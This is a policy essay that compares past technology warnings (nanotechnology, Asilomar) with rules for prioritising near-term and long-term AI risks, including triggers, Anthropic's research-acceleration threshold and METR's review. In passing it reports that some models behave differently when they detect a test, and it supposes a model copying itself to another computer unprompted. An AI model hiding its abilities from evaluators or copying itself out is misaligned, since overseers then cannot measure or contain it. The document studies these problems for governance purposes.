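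The public showed little sign of panic about nanotechnology. In a 2004 telephone survey of 1,536 Americans, 83% said they were very or somewhat hopeful after hearing a definition of it, and 74% were not worried. When they chose the most important of five risks to avoid, 32% named the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, while runaway nano-robots came last. Only 8% had read *Prey* or talked about it, and their views of the risks and benefits were not noticeably different from other people's. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that in Britain, Nick Pidgeon, a member of the academies' working group, found it "perhaps a little surprising", given the stories about grey goo, that most people who knew something about nanotechnology expected it to do good.

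*Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) used an experiment within the American survey to test how warnings affect opinion. The experiment gave people different descriptions of the technology, some stressing its benefits and some its risks. The descriptions shifted opinion in the expected direction, but not by much. Flagg puts the largest change at about 10%. Specific risks and benefits had more effect than general statements about the merits of science. According to NC State, a later survey on medical uses and human enhancement found that hearing about risks as well as benefits raised support among people who already knew of nanotechnology. Among those who had never heard of it, discussing the risks lowered support slightly.

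These results weaken the idea that a frightening story by a famous person is enough to turn the public against a technology. This story did not reach everybody, though, so the results are a weak test of what happens when one does. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, found that news coverage was sparse and mostly about progress. In 2009, 37% of Americans still said they had heard nothing about nanotechnology. Warnings about AI have reached far more people, many of whom use the technology every day.

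Researchers also considered whether support would grow as people learned more, a conjecture that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the "familiarity hypothesis". According to Besley's summary, the paper's experiment suggested that people given new information mainly fall back on the cultural outlook they already have. That would help explain why liberals and conservatives reacted so differently to the warnings about AI in 2026.

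If anything, the public may have worried too little about the hazards that existed. Experts usually see less risk in a new technology than other people do, but according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, nanotechnology researchers saw more risk to health and the environment than the public did. Critics complained throughout the decade that funders spent too little studying these effects. Speculation about grey goo is unlikely to be the reason, since newspapers seldom discussed any risk of nanotechnology and governments were mainly interested in its economic potential. The speculation seems to have taken up some philosophers' time and had very little other effect.

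### The pause in genetic engineering

Warnings about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources, had much larger effects. In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to make it and put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Laboratories mostly used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. People feared that a bacterium carrying the wrong genes could escape and spread cancer, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*.

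In April 1974, a committee of molecular biologists led by the biochemist Paul Berg recommended temporarily halting the most dangerous experiments, creating an advisory committee at the US National Institutes of Health, and holding an international conference. All three happened, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. The halt was voluntary, but scientists widely observed it.

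*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes the conference, which met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 140 people attended by invitation, mostly biologists, with a few lawyers, doctors and journalists. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed adequate containment, both physical (barriers such as sealed cabinets and filtered air) and biological (bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory). The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger both kinds had to be. Most research could resume on these terms, but a few kinds of experiment would have to wait. The participants wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as they learned more about the risks.

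The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. The guidelines covered research the NIH funded, so they did not bind private companies. That summer, Harvard's plans for a new laboratory caused a public row in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of ordinary residents, who spent months questioning scientists. The board decided the work could go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

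The feared infections did not appear. From 1979 the NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages, and within a few years most experiments needed little special containment. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### Needless alarm or useful caution

Some scientists came to see the episode as a mistake. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 call for a pause and later regretted it. In the view of those on his side, scientists frightened the public about a danger that did not exist, then spent years filling in forms and working in expensive laboratories. Cambridge is the best evidence for this view. Its residents would hardly have worried about cancer-spreading bacteria if biologists had not raised the possibility, so expert warnings probably did cause public alarm there,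 and that alarm delayed research.

The delay was short, however. The voluntary halt and the Cambridge moratorium each lasted about seven months, and neither covered all recombinant DNA work. The stricter containment lasted longer and must have slowed some useful research, though nobody can say how many discoveries it delayed. In return, scientists gained weakened strains of bacteria, biosafety committees that still review experiments, and a reputation for taking safety seriously. That reputation may have helped keep Congress from passing a law that would have been harder to relax.

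The harmless outcome alone doesn't show whether the precautions were needed, since they might have prevented an accident. But if containment had been holding back a serious danger, harm should have appeared as laboratories gave it up after the NIH relaxed the precautions. Decades of routine work without such harm suggest that most of the early fear was excessive. Berg and his colleagues could not have known this in 1974, but their rules suited that uncertainty because an agency could loosen them without going back to a legislature, much as Collingridge would have advised.

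There is little sign that concern about hypothetical bacteria led biologists to neglect ordinary laboratory accidents. A smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 had already discussed the hazards of working with cancer viruses, and careful containment also protects staff from familiar germs. A more serious omission was deliberate misuse, because the organisers left biological weapons off the 1975 agenda while the Soviet Union was secretly starting to use genetic engineering in its weapons programme. A conference about accidents in open laboratories could not have stopped that work, but the omission shows that defining a risk narrowly at the start can exclude a danger that is already developing.

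### How far the comparison reaches

These two cases are famous partly because the disasters never came, so they are a poor guide to how often early warnings are right. A longer list would include leaded petrol, where some doctors warned of poisoning in the 1920s but the industry's expert prevailed for decades. People also choose Asilomar because they like how it turned out. *Asilomar Case Summary* cites a 2010 news story about climate engineers who wanted to write their own rules, and in 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar to draw up the principles named after it.

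There is also no record of what would have happened without the warnings. The British inquiry might have studied nanoparticles even if nobody had heard of grey goo. If biologists had kept quiet in 1974, a journalist might have discovered the cancer experiments a few years later and caused a worse panic.

The circumstances of AI are less favourable in several ways. Berg's committee asked for a pause in its members' own work, and they stopped. The 2023 pause letter was addressed mainly to companies whose leaders had not signed it, and those companies went on training larger models. The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke its rules, but no public funder has similar power over the leading AI developers. Commercial pressure in genetics was only beginning, since Genentech, the field's first well-known company, was founded in 1976. AI companies were already competing for customers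 when the letter appeared.

Secrecy makes it harder to correct mistakes. Academic biologists published their methods and results, so others could check whether the bacteria were dangerous. Much of the evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it, as METR found when Anthropic redacted the most informative parts of its assessment.

Speed also matters. Officials can tighten flexible rules as well as loosen them, but tightening them prevents harm only if the evidence arrives first. Biologists could test their fears over several years on weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, but nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, and some of today's models already behave differently when they appear to recognise a test.

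## Rules for ordering near-term and long-term concerns

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had one kind of danger to contain, so they could start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in. A government dealing with AI faces many dangers at once, often with the same few officials working on all of them. It has to choose which concerns to act on first, which only to study, and what would change that order. It could use any of five rules: start with present harms, work on both kinds of concern through separate budgets, start with measures that serve both, agree now on conditions that will trigger stronger rules later, or start with the gravest risk.

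### Present harms first

The case for starting with present harms is that officials know who is suffering and often have a law to apply. A regulator that makes a bank correct its scoring program can find out within a year or two whether applicants are getting fairer decisions. Nobody can check a plan for controlling superintelligence that way, so under this rule long-term risk stays with researchers until it becomes more concrete. The White House took roughly this position in 2016, believing that almost the same policies would suit both concerns. Müller and Spielkamp hold a version of it today and want governments to concentrate on making companies accountable for AI.

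According to the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, the drawback of a near-term focus is that it reacts to problems only once they are apparent. That may be tolerable for a wrongly refused loan, which a court can put right, but not for harm that spreads in days or that nobody can undo. The rule also doesn't explain how a subject gets from research into policy, and neither did the 2016 White House plan.

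Labels can also go out of date. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping the term "long-term" because many forecasts of the decisive breakthrough had shrunk from decades to less than ten years. A ministry that postpones risks labelled "long-term" could keep postponing one that was distant when it was labelled but no longer is.

### Both at once

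Supporters of separate budgets deny that the two concerns compete much. The Future of Life Institute (2018) described their funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". It thought they competed little for talent too, because the two subjects tend to attract different people. Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) call both horizons critical in *Now, Later, and Lasting*, and offer ten recommendations meant to cover them together. Companies can divide the work similarly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pairs proposals on catastrophic risk with proposals on workers and the economy.

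Whether more spending on long-term AI risk reduces spending on present harms depends on whether the total grows. Suppose society spends 100 units on all AI risks, with 10 going to long-term risk and 90 to present harms. If long-term spending rises to 20 and the total stays fixed, spending on present harms falls to 80. If the new interest raises the total to 120, spending on present harms rises to 100. Häggström sets out both possibilities and thinks the evidence favours growth. As well as Grunewald's figures, he cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of action on present problems.

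But foundations can raise more money more easily than a parliament can add sitting days. The institute was also writing in 2018, when advanced AI safety was still too small a field to draw many staff away from other work. With separate budgets, two agencies may each build a laboratory to test the same model, while neither takes responsibility for a case like the lending program whose effects last for generations. Deciding to work on both at once also doesn't settle how to divide the money, since a government could spend 99% on present harms and 1% on loss of control, or the reverse, and be working on both.

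### Measures that serve both

If a measure helps with both near-term and long-term concerns, a government can adopt it before deciding which matter more. The usual candidates are incident reporting, outside testing, whistleblower protection, and liability for harm. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh give reasons to expect such measures to exist. Research, policies and partnerships developed for present problems can shape what happens later, and people who work on present problems can use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who study distant ones. For example, an exercise about a runaway system might reveal that forty banks rely on a credit-scoring service that none of them knows how to switch off.

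In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) apply this reasoning to regulation. They point out that testers who attack a model to see whether it will produce abuse also learn how easily people can manipulate it and what dangerous information it contains. Checks before release could catch both discriminatory programs and dangerous ones. If a carmaker has to pay for the damage its self-driving cars do, other developers may test more carefully too. Legislators can also amend a law more easily than write a new one, so a modest law on present harms makes it easier to adopt stricter rules later.

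Tokson and colleagues also argue that fear of catastrophe may win votes for broad regulation from people who care little about privacy or discrimination. The campaign against the federal moratorium on state laws showed that this can happen, but it doesn't always. California passed its law on catastrophic risk in 2025 while its bill on automated discrimination stalled. Legislators who worry about catastrophe can vote for a narrow bill that addresses it without supporting broader regulation.

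### How present AI could add to existential risk

A measure against a present harm would serve both concerns in a stronger sense if that harm made an existential catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that this could happen without AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "risk factor" to mean something that may not itself destroy humanity's future but makes such a disaster more likely or harder to handle. His standard example is war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

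They trace several paths of this kind:

- Rivalry over AI raises tension between nuclear powers and tempts developers to skimp on safety.
- Systems that choose what people see online spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions. In a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19, fewer people might then follow advice that would save lives.
- Surveillance helps a dictatorship to last. A permanent worldwide one would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even if everybody survived.

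On this view, a rule against disinformation protects voters now and may help in a later emergency. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show only that the paths exist, not how much risk they add, and they deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. With enough steps, one can connect almost any social problem to extinction. A government that accepted every such chain would conclude that nearly every policy served both near-term and long-term goals, and it would still not know which to put first.

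### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on why

People who disagree about superintelligence may still be able to support the same bill. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest doing this through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on a practical measure without resolving their deeper disagreement. The method suits urgent practical problems where the disagreement looks unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a precedent, since its drafters shared neither a religion nor a philosophy.

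Stix and Maas propose norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One person may worry about criminals using such research to exploit vulnerable people, and another about the open development of very advanced systems. They also suggest rules on military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets governments or companies steer what people think. They argue that a united group should have more influence because politicians may treat quarrelling experts as just another set of lobbies. They cite the scientists who agreed on clear goals in the 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They contrast this with nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley grossly oversimplified a complicated field. These few cases make it plausible that unity increases influence but don't establish it, since governments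 had other reasons to sign an arms treaty.

They are frank about the limits of such agreements:

- An agreement can be brittle. Because nobody has discussed the reasons, nobody knows which new question will break it.
- It is a stopgap. Two groups that hurry to agree on one policy may cut short the conversation that would have led both to a better one.
- It can be too vague. A certificate that requires three named safety tests gives a company something to do, while a promise of "responsible AI development" does not.

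The 2016 agreement between MIRI and the White House is an example of the first problem, as it did not outlast the assumption that AGI was far off. The EU expert group's final paragraph on long-term concerns is an example of the last. Stix was coordinating the group while she worked on the paper, though the paper uses no inside information. The method also assumes that AI policy is urgent, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that some people will dispute this.

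In 2023, technology ethicists Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommended ordinary risk management. Companies place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then choose whether to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it (for instance to an insurer) or terminate the activity that causes it. A chemical manufacturer can prevent spills this year while planning for the possibility that its business model will stop working. Governments could likewise act against AI bias while taking proportionate steps against loss of control.

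People using the grid have to say what they disagree about. Someone may accept that extinction is possible but think the government should tolerate the risk for now, which is a clearer position than calling the subject a distraction. But the grid doesn't show whether a likely, moderate harm should come before an unlikely, enormous one, and experts can't agree where to put extinction anyway. Sætra and Danaher also recognise that some critics regard measuring such a risk as political, since it lends weight to people whose influence these critics oppose. Sætra and Danaher therefore want people to separate how large a risk is from who gains when others discuss it. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different dividing line, between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit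 society.

A government that starts with measures serving both near-term and long-term concerns will still neglect problems specific to one or the other. Incident reports don't replace the income of a translator who has lost her work to software, and they don't prevent the theft of a dangerous model. Most shared measures are also procedures for finding problems, so the disagreement over priorities returns when someone has to decide what to forbid.

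### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a condition, fixed beforehand, that brings a stronger rule into force. It appeals mainly as a way to handle the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. The second edition of their report, published on 3 February 2026, makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report therefore describes the dilemma without arguing for early action.

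Waiting may not produce clear evidence, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* also mentions this problem.

With a trigger, a legislature can decide now that developers must meet a certain condition before releasing a model that gains a certain ability. If the ability never appears, the rule places little burden on anyone. Companies also know what to expect, and a rule is easier to agree on before anyone knows whose product it will stop. In the earlier calculation about acting now or waiting, a trigger makes late action more reliable, if it goes off in time.

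Each kind of trigger has a weakness. Computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, but it may be a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are more closely tied to danger, but testers may miss them. An incident is hard to dispute but may come too late. AAP also published a comment that there are still few quantitative benchmarks for managing such risks. The EU tied its duties to dates instead of conditions, and legislators then moved the dates.

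### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's own safety policy used to include a trigger: the company promised to stop training any AI that crossed a set threshold unless it could be certain the AI was safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in stopping alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

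The policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that AI's contribution explains a substantial part of it, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

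On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

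A good reason to count expectations is that a benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have done the work behind it, so a company that waits for the benchmark will always decide late. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Even an observed figure may leave the question open. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking it had not.

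But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company could also use the same freedom to forecast no acceleration.

The consequences are milder than the word "threshold" suggests. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and do more research on security and alignment. The policy recommends tougher steps for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to taking those alone. However, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so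 that safety and security measures could keep up. This doesn't in itself stop a company from using its new models for research, which is where the acceleration happens.

### Who should set and check triggers

A company knows its own models best, but it also loses money from any delay. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes an updated threshold for automated research, so the company revised the threshold only months before deciding that it had crossed it. The revision may well have been an improvement, but readers have to take the company's word for that, as they would not if a public body had made the change.

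Checks also need to be independent. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was very low. Its models had reached the top of the available tests, so it judged their abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. By November METR could look at much more, and it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact. That right is a useful safeguard, though readers still couldn't see any redacted material.

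Governments have the authority that METR lacks, but they are slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises the plan to require transparency first and write binding rules once there is more evidence. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a light transparency law, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. Legislators should put the stronger rule in the first law, with a trigger for when it takes effect, so that they don't have to pass a second law in a hurry.

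Anthropic's proposals have moved in this direction. In June, Anthropic (2026) suggested that the law cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. It added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for mandatory testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a halt to development neither feasible nor desirable.

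The most defensible division of work is for a legislature to decide which dangers matter and what response they require, and for an agency to choose how to measure them and update the method. Evaluators whom the company can neither appoint nor overrule should do the checking. The law also needs a way to loosen the rules, since a trigger that can only tighten them would make restrictions permanent even after a false alarm. Triggers can also address near-term risks. For example, a law could require an outside audit whenever a hiring program rejects women much more often than equally qualified men.

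### The gravest risk first

Under the last rule, policymakers multiply the size of each harm by its probability and start with the largest result. As with Price's rule, extinction can rank first even if it is unlikely. Many people consider extinction the gravest risk, but few openly conclude that other work should wait. Häggström quotes a sentence in which Hinton calls replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but also says that people must confront bias urgently. Häggström looked for safety researchers who wanted their colleagues in ethics to step back, and found hardly any.

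They have good reason to hesitate, because an additional official can sometimes do more good by working on a lesser danger. If thirty people already study loss of control and no one can think of a useful task for a thirty-first, she should work on voice-cloning fraud, even though extinction would be far worse. The rule also depends heavily on probabilities that experts put anywhere from zero to about a half. And it may favour biosecurity over work on rogue AI if misuse by people is the more likely catastrophe.

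### A regulator with forty staff

To compare the rules, consider a hypothetical regulator with forty staff that receives 3,600 complaints a year about fraud, discrimination and other present harms. Each complaints officer can handle 100 complaints a year. Each person who works on shared measures, such as incident reports and outside tests, prevents 50 complaints a year. People who work only on advanced AI prevent none.

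A year later, an outside laboratory reports that a model on the market copied itself to another computer during a test without being told to. Nobody was harmed. The regulator that relies on triggers had decided beforehand to move ten complaints officers to advanced AI for six months after such a finding. The table lists staff for complaints, shared measures and advanced AI, in that order, and gives the backlog as unanswered complaints per year.

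| Rule | Staff at first | Backlog | Staff after the finding | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | 34, 4, 2 | 0 | 34, 4, 2 | 0 |
| Both at once | 25, 0, 15 | 1,100 | 25, 0, 15 | 1,100 |
| Shared measures first | 14, 22, 4 | 1,100 | 14, 22, 4 | 1,500 |
| Triggers | 28, 8, 4 | 400 | 18, 8, 14 | 1,400 |
| Gravest risk first | 8, 4, 28 | 2,600 | 4, 4, 32 | 3,000 |

The office that puts present harms first doesn't react, because nobody has complained about the model. The office with separate budgets already has fifteen people who understand the finding, but it can't reassign anyone until the next financial year. In the office with shared measures, eight testers switch from looking for bias to looking for self-copying. The staff numbers stay the same, but those eight no longer prevent complaints, so the backlog grows by 400. This office's results also depend the most on an assumption,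 which is that its shared measures prevent some complaints. If they had prevented none, its first backlog would have been 2,200.

Now suppose investigators find after six months that the alarm was false, because a tester's own program had copied the model. The ten officers go back to complaints, but about 500 cases have been delayed. If half of such alarms are false, the regulator delays about 1,000 cases for every real alarm. That delay may be worth accepting to have fourteen people ready instead of four. The office that puts the gravest risk first has no obvious reason to send anyone back, since a false alarm doesn't make extinction any less grave.

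If a wave of voice-cloning scams brought 1,000 more complaints, the offices would need to move staff the other way, from advanced AI to complaints. Separate budgets would again prevent this. Triggers would help only if the regulator had also written one for this case, such as a rule that staff return from advanced AI when the backlog reaches a set size.

### Telling the public

Whichever rule a government adopts, it has to explain why it is preparing for something that may never happen. Britain's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, is the classic example of false reassurance. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera to show that beef was safe. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that officials had reassured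 people too much because they were so anxious to prevent an overreaction, and that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than officials fear. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a range of numbers around an estimate noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. A vague verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

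People also interpret probability words differently. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues found in many countries that readers take the phrase to mean a considerably lower probability, and that they understand it better when the number appears beside it. For AI risks, the number also needs an explanation, because people who answered "5%" might have answered quite differently if asked in another format.

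A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covering more than 27,000 people, found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour, and did so more when they described an effective response. Most of that research concerned things like smoking and vaccination, where the response is obvious. Citizens can do very little about how a laboratory trains its AI models, so officials should at least say what the government is doing. The experiments on uncertainty are similarly limited, because they dealt with quantities such as unemployment, for which statisticians have data. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI vary because people disagree, so officials should not present a range from zero to 50% as if it were a margin of error.

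Anthropic's November 2026 announcement was a poor model for informing the public. The news appeared in a securities filing, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom. A reader who heard that an AI company had "met a safety threshold" might reasonably think that its product had passed a test, or that a dangerous machine was already running. A ministry could instead say that no harm had occurred, that the company expected AI to greatly speed up its research, and that outsiders could not yet check this forecast. It could also say what the government would do if the forecast proved right.
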